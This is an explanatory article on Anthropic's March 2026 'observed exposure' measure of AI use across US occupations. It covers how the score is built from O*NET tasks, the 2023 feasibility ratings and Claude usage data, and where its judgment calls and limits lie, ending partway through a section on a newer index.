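# Anthropic's March 2026 "observed exposure" study of AI and the labor market

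## How economists measured jobs' exposure to AI before March 2026

Observed exposure is a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how much of an occupation's work people already do with a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that reads and writes text. A task counts only if a language model could plausibly speed it up and people use Claude for it at work. Tasks that people hand over entirely count for more than tasks they work through with Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Claude's developer, Anthropic, introduced the measure in *Labor market impacts of AI* on March 5, 2026. They scored US occupations and checked whether workers in the high-scoring ones had fared worse since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They found no systematic rise in unemployment, and a barely significant drop in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start jobs in exposed occupations.

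The March 2026 study relied mostly on existing sources: a government list of job tasks, a 2023 rating of which tasks a language model could speed up, Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for, and the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. The new score therefore has the weaknesses of each source.

Unemployment jumped within weeks of the arrival of COVID-19, and the cause was obvious without a measure of exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory think AI's effects may appear more slowly, like those of the internet or trade with China, which would make them hard to separate from the effects of the business cycle and trade policy. In such cases economists usually compare workers who are highly exposed to the new technology with workers who are barely exposed. The accuracy of the comparison depends on the measure used to sort workers into the two groups.

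### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask whether a machine could do or help with each one. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, trace this approach to a 2003 article by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who argued that computers substitute for people in routine tasks and complement them in nonroutine tasks that require thought or dealing with other people. For example, language models can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom, so a teacher is less exposed than someone who can do their entire job from a laptop at home.

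Economists cannot predict employment from this approach alone. A machine that takes over one task may make the worker more valuable at the others, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo wrote in 2018 that automation can also create new tasks. But the approach is flexible enough to describe work in the past as well. Liu et al. (2025) had a language model write task descriptions for US Census occupations in each decade from 1850 to 2010, and counted a task as exposed to a new technology when its description closely resembled the patents of the time.

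Economists usually take the list of tasks in present-day jobs from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Version 30.2 covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs. In the 2006 release, for example, data entry keyers, who type information from documents into computer systems, had nine tasks. The top two were comparing data with the source documents to catch errors, and compiling, sorting and checking data before entering it. Child care workers had 20 tasks, beginning with supporting children's emotional and social development, and shared none with data entry keyers.

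That lack of overlap is typical because O\*NET's task statements are free-form prose specific to each occupation. They describe well what people do at work but provide no ready scale for comparing occupations, so somebody has to read the tasks and rate them. O\*NET also has standardized "work activities" and rates each one's importance to an occupation from 0 to 100 (assisting and caring for others gets 84 for child care workers and 4 for data entry keyers), but these activities are often too broad to determine what a technology can do.

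### The offshoring forecast and other precedents

In *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?* (2009), the Princeton economist Alan Blinder tried to estimate how many American jobs could move abroad. He had hoped to compute the answer mechanically from O\*NET, but gave up after seeing what mechanical methods produced. An earlier index, which inferred tradability from how geographically concentrated an occupation was, had rated lawyers and judges 96% tradable and data entry keyers 7%. O\*NET has an activity called communicating with persons outside the organization, but it doesn't distinguish a telemarketer's phone calls from face-to-face meetings.

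So he and a research assistant read the descriptions and used their own judgment to score 817 occupations out of 100. A job scored 25 or less if the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States, as taxi drivers and surgeons do. It scored above 75 if the worker could be anywhere, even far from colleagues, and computer programmers and data entry keyers got 100. Jobs whose workers had to be with their unit scored in between, depending on whether the whole unit could move abroad, as most factories can.

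The estimated share of US jobs that could move abroad depended on the cutoff used. Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, give figures of 22.2%, 25.6% and 29.0% for three cutoffs; other researchers' estimates ran from 11% to 38%. Blinder and Krueger also point out that every occupation-level index gives a single score to jobs that may differ. For example, some secretarial jobs could easily move abroad and others could not.

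Ten years later the economist Adam Ozimek, then at the freelancing website Upwork, matched Blinder's scores to Census Bureau employment data for 414 occupations. *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek 2019) found no relationship between an occupation's score and its job growth over the decade. The share of people working from home, however, had grown most in the occupations with the highest scores. Upwork had a commercial interest in good news about remote work, but both results rest on public data. They show that the index was a poor guide to which occupations would shrink, though some jobs may still have gone abroad, since growing demand could have made up for the losses.

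Blinder wrote repeatedly that only a fraction of offshorable jobs would move, and he told readers not to treat his scores as probabilities. His index correctly identified jobs that people could do at a distance, but employers used that possibility differently from how many readers had feared. Ratings of which tasks a language model can speed up likewise measure what is feasible, and computer programmers and data entry keyers again rank near the top.

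Massenkoff and McCrory open their study with the offshoring case as a reason for humility, then give others. Government projections of occupational growth have been right about direction but have predicted little beyond what a linear extrapolation of past trends would. Some of the biggest questions also remain unsettled even in hindsight. They cite Graetz and Michaels (2018) and Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), which reached opposing conclusions about how industrial robots affected employment. Economists also still dispute how many American jobs were lost to the "China shock", the surge of imports from China, more than a decade after Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) estimated its local effects. The two Anthropic economists therefore decided to fix a method before any large effect of AI was visible and rerun it as new data came in. An analyst who chooses a method after seeing the effects has more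 room to find a pattern that fits.

### The 2023 rating of what language models could speed up

The feasibility half of observed exposure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. The study rated O\*NET's tasks by whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half, with no loss of quality. "No loss" meant that whoever received the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Raters were told to imagine a worker of average expertise with an ordinary laptop, and a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year's events.

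The answers translate into a number that the authors call β (beta):

- β = 1 if the language model alone could halve the time. Translating a text and summarizing a document of moderate length are examples.
- β = 0.5 if the model alone would not save that much, but software built on top of it could. Searching an organization's own files falls here, as does a program that suggests live replies to customer service agents.
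- β = 0 if neither would do. A task that is mostly physical, such as cleaning and repairing equipment, gets a zero, and so does one that requires a great deal of contact in person.

A task with β = 0.5 has the same potential time saving as one with β = 1, but it is discounted because somebody would first have to make an extra investment. The value does not mean that the model can do half the task. The size of the discount is a convention, which Mouchel and colleagues call a choice that no data can settle. Eloundou and colleagues also report results that give such tasks no credit or full credit. The average share of exposed tasks is about 15% with no credit and around half with full credit.

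Both people and an AI model did the rating. The authors labeled activities that clearly required physical effort or manual dexterity. Contractors experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models labeled the rest, along with a subset of the full task statements. Separately, an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, rated every pairing of task and occupation under a slightly reworded rubric. The paper treats the human labels as its main results, but according to Mouchel and colleagues, later researchers adopted GPT-4's scores as the benchmark.

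Eloundou and colleagues' human and GPT-4 labels matched on 65.6% of tasks under the three-way scale, with a correlation of 0.59. On the narrower question of whether a language model alone would be enough, they matched on 80.8% of tasks, but the correlation was only 0.22. Humans and GPT-4 both answered "no" for the great majority of tasks, so they could agree often while still choosing rather different tasks for a "yes". The two sets of ratings were much more alike when averaged over each occupation's tasks. Eloundou and colleagues also acknowledged that their annotators knew language models well but had not worked in most of the occupations they were judging, and that GPT-4's answers shifted with the wording of the prompt.

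"GPTs are GPTs" scores each occupation by taking a weighted average of its tasks' exposure scores (β), counting tasks that O\*NET marks as "core" twice as much as "supplemental" ones. For example, an occupation with three core tasks with β of 1, 0.5 and 0, and one supplemental task with β of 1, scores (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 7, or about 0.57. Using this method, the paper estimates that 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half. The method doesn't account for how important each task is to the job, which the paper acknowledges leads to some odd results, such as a fairly high score for barbers.

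This procedure does not measure whether a model could replace the worker. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure as a proxy for economic impact that does not separate technology that helps workers from technology that displaces them. In one of their examples, an allergist's task of prescribing medication gets 0.5 because a model could suggest diagnoses and write up the prescription, but a doctor still has to make the decision. Similarly, if a clerk spends four hours a day on a task with β = 1, the rating implies that two hours would be enough. The employer might then cut the clerk's hours, expect twice the output, or assign other work, and β does not predict which.

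There are many other measures, some derived from patents or lists of human abilities. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, used five measures from four papers and said that most earlier analyses had used only one. The 2023 ratings nevertheless remained the standard reference, and researchers were still using them in 2026. By then, models were far more capable than the one described in the rubric, so β is a questionable upper limit on what AI can do.

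### What people use Claude for

Ratings of whether AI could do a task cannot show whether people use it for that task. Anthropic addresses this gap with the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets on how people use Claude. The first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, set out the method using a million conversations from one week in December 2024 on the free and Pro versions of the Claude chat application.

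Claude sorts the conversations inside Clio, a system that lets researchers study conversations in aggregate without reading them individually. A small Claude model first checks whether a conversation might involve an occupational task, and drops it if not. Claude then matches each remaining conversation to one of almost 20,000 O\*NET tasks. That is too many to give the model at once, so the researchers arranged the tasks in a tree with 12 broad headings at the top and 474 narrower ones below them. Claude picks the best heading at each level until it reaches a task. A question about chromosomes might go from scientific research to genetics and bioinformatics, and from there to the task "Analyze chromosomes found in biological specimens". To protect privacy, the researchers leave out tasks with fewer than 15 conversations or five user accounts. When several occupations share a task, the researchers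 divide its conversations equally among them.

Handa and colleagues checked 150 matches by hand and judged 86% acceptable at the level of individual tasks and 95.3% at the top level of the task hierarchy. They also grouped similar conversations, matched the groups to tasks, and compared the results with those from matching conversations individually. The correlations between the two methods were at least 0.95 for broad occupational categories, but the rank correlation for individual tasks fell as low as 0.22. Part of the reason is that O\*NET contains many near-duplicates, such as two differently worded tasks about diagnosing computer faults, and chance determines which one a conversation is matched to. The Index is therefore more reliable for whole categories of work than for the single tasks from which observed exposure starts.

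The usage counts also include people outside each occupation. For example, anyone who asks Claude for a diet plan adds to the count for dietitians. Handa and colleagues found that 23% of the conversations that passed their screen were not for work. A later report, Anthropic (2026), used data from November 2025 and also classified each conversation directly as work, education or personal use.

The Index also records how people use Claude for a task. On the project's home page, Anthropic describes automated use as delegating to Claude and augmentative use as collaborating with it. Automated use takes two forms. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over the whole task, such as formatting a document, and accepts the result. In a "feedback loop", the user mainly reports what happened, as when a programmer pastes in one error message after another until the code runs. Augmentative use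 takes three forms: refining a draft with Claude over several rounds, asking for an explanation to learn something, and having Claude check work the user has already done. Claude also assigns these labels, and human reviewers thought it had chosen the best one in 90.7% of 150 cases.

In that first sample, 57% of conversations were augmentative and 43% automated. Automated use overtook augmentative use in August 2025, but by November it had fallen back to 45%, compared with 52% for augmentative use. Traffic through the API, which other companies' software uses to call Claude without a person in the chat window, is mostly automated.

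The labels "automation" and "augmentation" describe how someone uses Claude in a conversation, not whether AI replaces a worker. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, define automation as a change in work tasks that directly replaces human labor, and then list Anthropic's two forms of automated use as its types. But a manager who has Claude write an email in one go has automated that task without losing their job. Handa and colleagues also could not see what users did with Claude's answers. Someone who rewrites a "directive" reply in another program is collaborating with Claude, so the true share of augmentative use may be higher than the measured share.

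### Checking scores against the job market

To see how workers in each scored occupation were doing, Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey of US households that produces the official unemployment rate. The CPS is suitable because unemployed respondents report their previous job, so researchers can assign them an exposure score. The comparison leaves out young people who have never worked, since they have no previous job to report. Other researchers have used different sources. A Stanford study, for example, used payroll records.

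CPS respondents describe their work in their own words, and a trained coder assigns each description one of several hundred occupation codes. Blinder and Krueger quote a respondent to a similar survey who gave their occupation as "work in the lobby" and turned out to clean tables and mop floors. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns note that O\*NET is more detailed than the CPS codes and splits some CPS occupations into several entries. Massenkoff and McCrory matched the two using a conversion table from the EIG study. Each step adds some error, and randomly misclassifying workers tends to make real differences between groups look smaller.

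The comparison itself is a difference-in-differences, which measures how the gap between two groups changes after an event. The figures below are invented.

| Unemployment rate | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed workers | 3.0% | 3.6% | +0.6 |
| Unexposed workers | 5.0% | 5.4% | +0.4 |
| Gap (exposed minus unexposed) | −2.0 | −1.8 | +0.2 |

Unemployment rose by 0.6 points among exposed workers and 0.4 points among unexposed workers, so some of the exposed group's rise would probably have happened anyway. The difference-in-differences estimate is the gap between the two rises, 0.2 points. The exposed group had lower unemployment throughout, but this doesn't affect the estimate. The method is useful because it removes the effect of a general slowdown that raised both rates equally, though it would also remove any effect of AI that hit both groups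 equally.

The 0.2-point change is the effect of AI only if the gap would have stayed at −2.0 without AI. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually check whether the gap was steady in the years before the event and look for anything else that might have moved it. Exposed and unexposed workers do very different jobs, so a slump in construction or a wave of layoffs at banks could shift the gap even if AI had no effect.

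## How observed exposure is calculated

Anthropic published the study on its website as a short research note with a separate mathematical appendix. Massenkoff and McCrory present observed exposure as a measure of "AI displacement risk" and hope it will help identify vulnerable jobs before any displacement is visible. They also write that the method could be extended to other countries and to usage data from other sources.

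Anthropic released the scores for occupations and individual tasks on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and AI models. Mouchel and colleagues count 17,992 distinct tasks in the task file. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, Yu (2026) uses the file to compare AI exposure with working conditions, and warns that the scores are "not simply observed adoption" because Anthropic's thresholds and weights are already built into them. Anyone who wants to try a different threshold has to recalculate the scores from the usage data.

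### Scoring a task

Massenkoff and McCrory describe the calculation in words and leave the equations to the appendix. Two later papers restate the formula: Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, and, in more detail, Mouchel and colleagues. Each task's score is a product of three numbers:

task score = usage gate × feasibility gate × automation factor

- The usage gate is 1 if the Claude data contain at least 100 work-related observations of the task, and 0 otherwise.
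- The feasibility gate is 1 if the task's theoretical exposure (β) is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
- The automation factor runs from 0.5, if all the use is augmentative, to 1, if all of it is automated.

A task scores zero if it fails either gate and at least 0.5 if it passes both.

The usage data come from two samples, taken August 4–11 and November 13–20, 2025, and combine work-related conversations in the Claude chat application with API traffic. According to Mouchel and colleagues, the threshold of 100 observations is about 0.0025% of the traffic, which implies a total of roughly four million. They describe the threshold as a safeguard for privacy and reliability. A handful of conversations might be misclassified, and might reveal something about the people who had them.

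If Anthropic reruns the study with a sample of a different size, it will have to choose between keeping the threshold as a count and keeping it as a percentage. In a sample of four million, 100 observations are 0.0025% of traffic, but in a sample of eight million, 0.0025% would be 200 observations. If Anthropic kept the threshold at 100, more tasks would pass because the sample was larger. If it kept the percentage, a task could drop out even though people used Claude for it more than before, because other uses had grown faster.

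Massenkoff and McCrory split observations between O\*NET tasks with very similar wording, so that a task's score depends less on which wording Claude chose. The split can also change which tasks pass the usage gate. If Claude matched 300 conversations to one wording and none to the other, an even split would give each task 150, and both would pass. With only 150 conversations, each would get 75 and both would fail, although one would have passed without the split.

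According to Steele and Cruz, the feasibility gate excludes about 44% of tasks. A task that passes counts the same whether its β is 0.5 or 1. Most passing tasks have the lower rating. In Mouchel and colleagues' breakdown of the 2023 ratings, 41.4% of all tasks have a β of 0.5 and 13.5% have a β of 1. There is a reasonable case for treating the two ratings alike. If people now regularly use Claude for a task at work, the missing software that lowered its rating in 2023 is probably less of an obstacle now. But the usage data do not show whether Claude halves the time the task takes, which is what β was meant to capture.

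The automation factor depends on how people use Claude for the task:

automation factor = 0.5 + 0.5 × (automated work chats + API traffic) / (all work chats + API traffic)

For example, suppose a task has 100 work-related chats, 40 of them automated, and 300 API records. The automated share is (40 + 300) / 400, or 0.85, and the factor is 0.925. Without the API traffic, the factor would be 0.7. API traffic raises a task's score both by increasing this factor and by helping the task reach 100 observations.

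The formula counts all API traffic as fully automated. Mouchel and colleagues chose this because API use is associated with deeper integration into a company's workflow. API traffic often is automated, as when a program sorts incoming customer messages with nobody watching. But a company could also use the API to build a writing assistant whose users revise every draft, and the formula would count that as full automation too.

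### From tasks to an occupation

An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the share of working time each task takes. O\*NET does not record these shares. Mouchel and colleagues report that Massenkoff and McCrory used Claude to estimate them. Claude also matches conversations to tasks and labels each conversation as automated or augmentative, so the score depends on Claude's output in at least three places.

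McCrory and Alex Tamkin, also of Anthropic, had estimated time shares similarly in a 2025 study. They gave a language model a short description of each task and asked how much time workers in the occupation spend on it. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) points out that Tamkin and McCrory checked only whether differently worded prompts gave consistent answers. A model could give the same wrong answer every time, and only outside data, such as workers' own reports, would reveal the error.

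Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose an alternative that relies less on a model's direct estimates. They use O\*NET's surveys for how often workers do each task. A language model judges only which of two tasks takes longer to do once, and the researchers solve for durations that fit these judgments and add up to a normal working day. They also collected data from workers in several occupations to check the results.

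Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that weighting tasks by time can change a job's exposure a lot. For example, under the 2023 study's weighting, in which core tasks count double, 44% of massage therapists' tasks are exposed, including keeping treatment records and referring clients to other therapists. They estimate that those tasks take up only 16% of the therapists' working time. Time weighting also replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations, with analytical jobs taking the place of clerical ones.

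These results concern theoretical exposure and compare time weights with the core-and-supplemental weights from 2023. They don't test Claude's time estimates. Steele and Cruz write that Massenkoff and McCrory found that time weighting made little difference to observed exposure. Both findings could be right, since the ranking of about 800 occupations can stay much the same overall while many of the top 25 change.

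### A worked example

The job below is invented. It has four tasks, and people use Claude at work for all of them.

| Task | Share of time | β | Observations | Automated share | Task score | Contribution to job's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1 | 5,000 | 80% | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | 2,000 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 20% | 1 | 60 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| D | 10% | 0 | 900 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

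Tasks A and B both meet the two requirements. Task A's automation factor is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9. Task B's is the minimum, 0.5, because people use Claude for it only collaboratively. Task C is just as feasible as task A but scores 0 because it has too few observations. Task D has plenty of observations but also scores 0, because the 2023 raters thought a language model would not save enough time on it. Weighted by time share, tasks A and B contribute 0.36 and 0.15, so the job's observed exposure is 0.51. Its average β, using the same time shares, is 0.75.

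The 0.51 is neither the share of this job that Claude does nor the share of these workers who use Claude. Two jobs with the same score might have quite different futures. One could score 0.5 because people use Claude collaboratively for every one of its tasks, and the other because people hand over half of the work entirely and never use Claude for the rest.

This job's observed exposure could reach 0.9, the share of time spent on tasks that pass the feasibility gate, even though its average β is only 0.75. Task B, for example, would score 1, twice its β, if people began handing it over completely. Subtracting observed exposure from average β therefore doesn't give the exact amount of feasible work that people have yet to bring to Claude.

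### What changes a score

A small change in use can cause the largest possible jump in a task's score. If task C went from 99 observations to 100, its score would rise from 0 to 0.5 and the job's score from 0.51 to 0.61. If use of task A grew tenfold with the same automated share, its score and the job's would stay the same.

The occupation scores that researchers previously took from the Anthropic Economic Index were shares of all Claude conversations, so they measured volume of use, which observed exposure does not count. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) used such scores for their main results in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*. Computer programmers had 6.16% of Claude use and data entry keyers 0.02%, a ratio of about 300 to 1. The observed exposure of these two occupations is 0.75 and 0.67. The newer scores also reflect later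 data and API traffic, but most of the difference in scale comes from no longer counting volume. Shares of conversations also have to fall for some occupations when they rise for others, whereas observed exposure can rise for all occupations at once.

Ignoring volume keeps programmers' heavy use of Claude from outweighing everyone else's. But the score doesn't distinguish a task that a few enthusiasts bring to Claude from one that a whole profession brings to it. A hundred observations over two weeks is very few for an occupation with a million workers, and a task with 100 automated observations scores 1 even if nearly everyone in the occupation still does it by hand. Steele and Cruz therefore overstate Claude's share of the work when they suggest that a task's score can be interpreted as the fraction of the task that Claude was handling in late 2025.

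*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) describes the measure as the 2023 rating weighted by shares of Claude conversations. A job's score would then rise with its share of Claude use even for tasks already far above the threshold, which would not happen under the formula given by Mouchel and colleagues and by Steele and Cruz.

Observed exposure never counts Claude use for tasks with a β of zero, however common that use becomes. Anthropic found that such tasks made up only 3% of Claude use in its first four Economic Index reports, so this rule excluded little. It could exclude more if people started using newer models for tasks that models couldn't handle in 2023 and nobody had updated the ratings. Massenkoff and McCrory list such an update among possible improvements.

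Few tasks meet both conditions. Mouchel and colleagues found scores above zero for 1,354 of the 17,992 tasks in the released file. Of the 16,956 tasks they could match to their own data, 1,288 (7.6%) scored above zero. A zero can mean that people do the task without AI, that they use a different company's product, or that the task is too rare to appear 100 times in the samples. It can also mean that people use Claude for the task but the 2023 rating excludes it, as with task D.

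The average score across all matched tasks is 0.067, which works out to an average of about 0.88 for the tasks that pass, meaning those that score above zero. That corresponds to an automated share of roughly three-quarters, well above the 45% that Anthropic measured in chat conversations in November 2025, probably because the formula counts all API traffic as automated. Although the automation factor can range from 0.5 to 1, most of the variation in scores is between tasks at zero and tasks near 0.9.

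Occupation scores are mostly low as a result, averaging 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.12, according to Steele and Cruz. When Hyman and colleagues applied observed exposure to unemployment claims in California, a score of 0.096 was enough to put a claim in the top quarter. A job could reach that level with a single task that takes a fifth of working time and that people do collaboratively with Claude (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1), so one task crossing the 100-observation threshold could move an occupation from a score of zero into the most exposed quarter.

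### The authors' judgment calls

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step involves a judgment call, and they list four:

- whether β should enter as 0, 0.5 and 1 or in some other form
- how much use counts as "significant"
- what to do about tasks that closely resemble heavily used ones but are too rare to show up in the samples themselves
- how much more automated use should count than augmentative use

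Augmentative use counts at half weight in the score, which amounts to a guess that handing tasks over to AI threatens jobs more than working with it does. Anthropic describes the score's components as aspects of AI use that the researchers "think are predictive of job impacts". The usage data cannot show whether half is the right weight, because it contains no information about what later happened to anyone's job.

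The choices have a large effect on the score of the invented job. Each row below changes one choice and leaves the others alone.

| Choice | Job's score |
|---|---|
| As in the study | 0.51 |
| Multiply each task's score by its β | 0.435 |
| Lower the threshold to 50 observations | 0.61 |
| Give augmentative use no weight | 0.32 |
| Give augmentative use full weight | 0.70 |
| Weight all four tasks equally instead of by time | 0.35 |

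Massenkoff and McCrory reply that such choices barely affect how occupations rank. They recalculated the scores under many answers to these questions and compared the resulting rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. They describe the correlations as "exceedingly high". By comparison, Mouchel and colleagues find a Spearman correlation of 0.70 between observed exposure and the 2023 ratings averaged by occupation, so adding the usage data reorders occupations considerably.

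The high correlations are plausible because changing the weight on augmentative use has little effect on most task scores. More than nine in ten tasks score zero whatever the weight, and most of the others change only modestly because the formula already treats them as largely automated. An occupation's rank depends mainly on how much of its time goes to tasks that meet both criteria for a nonzero score. The threshold and the treatment of near-duplicates are more likely to matter, since they determine which tasks meet those criteria.

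Stable rankings are useful for the study's main test, which compares unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest scores with unemployment among workers in occupations that score zero. If another reasonable formula puts nearly the same workers into those groups, it should give nearly the same result. Occupations close to a cutoff could still switch groups, but this would hardly change a correlation calculated over all occupations.

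But a high rank correlation shows only that two formulas put occupations in a similar order, not that the scores are right. Suppose three occupations score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 under one formula and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 under another. The Spearman correlation is 1, but the lowest score triples and the average almost doubles. Any claim about how much of a job or an industry AI already covers depends on the level of the scores, and therefore on the judgment calls.

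Mouchel and colleagues show a similar effect with real data. They compared observed exposure with the 2023 ratings and with four versions of their own index. The Spearman correlations were almost identical, from 0.69 to 0.70, but the Pearson correlations, which also depend on the distances between scores, ranged from 0.60 to 0.69. They conclude that these distances matter for any policy that uses the scores themselves, such as a retraining program for everyone in occupations above a set score.

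The credit given to tasks with β = 0.5 shows the size of this effect most clearly. Using only the 2023 ratings, Mouchel and colleagues counted the US workers in occupations with an average exposure above 0.5. They found 5.5 million when tasks with β = 0.5 got no credit, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. Observed exposure gives these tasks no credit until they reach 100 observations, then full credit.

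The robustness check also can't detect errors in the underlying data, because every version starts from the same two samples of Claude use and the same 2023 ratings. If lawyers mostly used a rival product, for example, every version would have too few observations of their tasks, so the rankings would agree with one another but place lawyers too low.

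## The gap between what AI could do and what Claude was used for

Massenkoff and McCrory use a radar chart to compare theoretical and observed exposure in 22 broad job categories. Theoretical exposure is how much of a category's work a language model could speed up, according to the 2023 ratings. It is 94% for computer and mathematical work, where observed exposure is 33%, and 90% for office and administrative work. The paper's text gives no observed figure for office work, and Fortune (2026) described it only as a fraction of the theoretical one.

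Massenkoff and McCrory conclude that AI "is far from reaching its theoretical capability". A radar chart makes such gaps look larger than they are, because area grows with the square of the values. If every category stood at 94% and 33%, the blue area would be eight times as large as the red area, even though 94 is less than three times 33. According to Fortune, Peter Walker, head of insights at Carta, turned the figures into a bar chart.

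### What the percentages average

Massenkoff and McCrory calculated each category's figure by averaging task scores within each occupation, weighted by working time, and then averaging the occupations' scores, weighted by employment. Large occupations therefore count for more than small ones. If a category had 900,000 workers in an occupation that scores 20% and 100,000 in one that scores 80%, its average would be 26%. Computer programmers score 75%, but the computing category averages 33%, so many other computing workers must be in jobs that score far less.

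The blue area is harder to interpret because its size depends on how much credit goes to tasks with a theoretical exposure (β) of 0.5, which a language model could speed up only with added software. Massenkoff and McCrory describe the area as β in their text, which would mean half credit, but in their caption they call it the share of tasks that language models "could theoretically perform", which suggests full credit.

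The averages were probably calculated with full credit. With half credit, computer and mathematical work could average 94% only if at least 88% of its working time went to tasks with a β of 1. For office work, that share would have to be at least 80%. Only 13.5% of all tasks have a β of 1. Mouchel and colleagues calculated that even legal work, much of which is reading and writing, averages just 0.49 with half credit.

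If these tasks do get full credit, the blue area is the share of working time spent on tasks that pass the study's feasibility test. The red area can't exceed the blue area, and would match it only if people handed over every feasible task completely. If computing workers used Claude collaboratively for all of their feasible tasks, observed exposure would be 47%, and the chart would still show AI at half its potential.

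But the discount for collaborative use explains little of the present gap. Tasks with enough Claude use to count have an average score of about 0.88, so a category score of 33% implies that they take up a little under 40% of computing workers' time. More than half of their time goes to tasks that a language model could speed up but that appeared fewer than 100 times in the study's data.

Under the 2023 ratings, a task is feasible if a model could at least halve the time it takes. If a model exactly halved the time for each feasible task, computing work would still take slightly more than half as many hours as before. The caption's wording could also lead readers to think, wrongly, that AI could do 94% of this work.

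### Why people don't bring feasible tasks to Claude

Massenkoff and McCrory suggest several reasons for the gap. The model may not be good enough at the task in practice, the law may restrict its use, the task may require particular software, or a person may have to check every result. Their example is the O\*NET task "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies". It has a β of 1, and they agree that a language model could speed it up, but they had not seen Claude do it.

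A language model could easily draft the message to the pharmacy. But it would need the patient's record, and someone authorized to approve the refill would have to take responsibility for the decision. The 2023 rating covers only how long the task takes, not who is allowed to do it.

Better models would remove only some of these obstacles. Software that connects a model to medical records could take years to reach most clinics, and the rules on who may authorize a prescription might never change. Massenkoff and McCrory still expect that "the red area will grow to cover the blue" as capabilities advance and adoption spreads. They don't estimate how much of the gap each obstacle accounts for, and they couldn't do so from the usage data, because a task scores zero whether the law forbids using AI for it or nobody has thought of trying.

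Task-specific obstacles also cannot explain why some people use AI and others who do the same work don't. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used a nationally representative US survey to measure AI use by occupation and task. It found AI use in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers used it. Exposure scores explained some of the variation in use, "but far from all". Claude's market share cannot explain these differences, because the survey covers generative AI of any kind.

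Employers may also have to reorganize work before they benefit much from AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which Massenkoff and McCrory wrote with Nathan Wilmers, draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. Rating tasks one at a time doesn't account for these changes. If a model halves the time it takes to write a report that then waits a week for approval, the company gains little until it also changes the approval process. Companies that don't use Claude may face other obstacles, which these interviews could not reveal.

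Part of the gap may come from how Claude matches conversations to tasks. Computing accounts for more Claude use than any other category, yet by the estimate above, most computing work time goes to tasks with too little Claude use to count. If Claude files most requests for code under a few O\*NET tasks, related tasks in neighboring occupations will look unused. Massenkoff and McCrory split observations between tasks with nearly the same meaning, which should account for the closest matches but not for tasks that are only loosely related.

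### How well the ratings predict use

Massenkoff and McCrory pooled four Anthropic Economic Index reports and found that Claude was used mostly for tasks with the highest 2023 rating. Tasks with a β of 1 made up 68% of use, and tasks with a β of 0 only 3%. The table compares these figures with how common each rating is in Mouchel and colleagues' breakdown.

| 2023 rating | Share of O\*NET tasks | Share of Claude use |
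|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 13.5% | 68% |
| β = 0.5 | 41.4% | about 29% |
| β = 0 | about 45% | 3% |

The average task with a β of 1 therefore gets about seven times as much use as the average task with a β of 0.5. Massenkoff and McCrory take the figures as evidence that theoretical capability and actual use are highly correlated.

The correlation is much weaker for whether people bring a feasible task to Claude at all. Mouchel and colleagues' results imply that about 19% of tasks with a β of 1 had enough Claude use to score above zero, compared with 15% of tasks with a β of 0.5. Given two feasible tasks, one with enough use and one without, guessing from the 2023 rating would identify the one with enough use only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A few very popular tasks, such as writing and fixing code, can account for most of the volume even though about four in five tasks with the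 top rating have too little use to score above zero.

The ratings are good for identifying work that hardly anyone does with Claude, such as cleaning equipment, but they are little help in predicting which parts of the blue area will turn red next.

### A ceiling based on judgments

The 2023 ratings did not come from testing a language model on the tasks. Mouchel and colleagues object that the ratings reflect the built-in assumptions of a single proprietary model, GPT-4, and draw on no evidence about the workplace or about what AI systems had been shown to do. GPT-4 was also not required to give reasons that anyone could inspect. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that the ratings are tied to the models of early 2023 and could be updated.

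Human raters also labeled the tasks in 2023, and their averages for whole occupations resembled GPT-4's, so the ratings aren't peculiar to GPT-4. But neither the human raters nor GPT-4 tested anything, and their ratings for tasks with a β of 0.5 relied on assumptions about software that often did not yet exist.

Mouchel and colleagues built a newer index to find out how much such choices matter. They had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rate all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in O\*NET. Each model rated whether a hypothetical 2026 system that can plan, browse the web and use ordinary office software could halve the time a task takes at equal quality.

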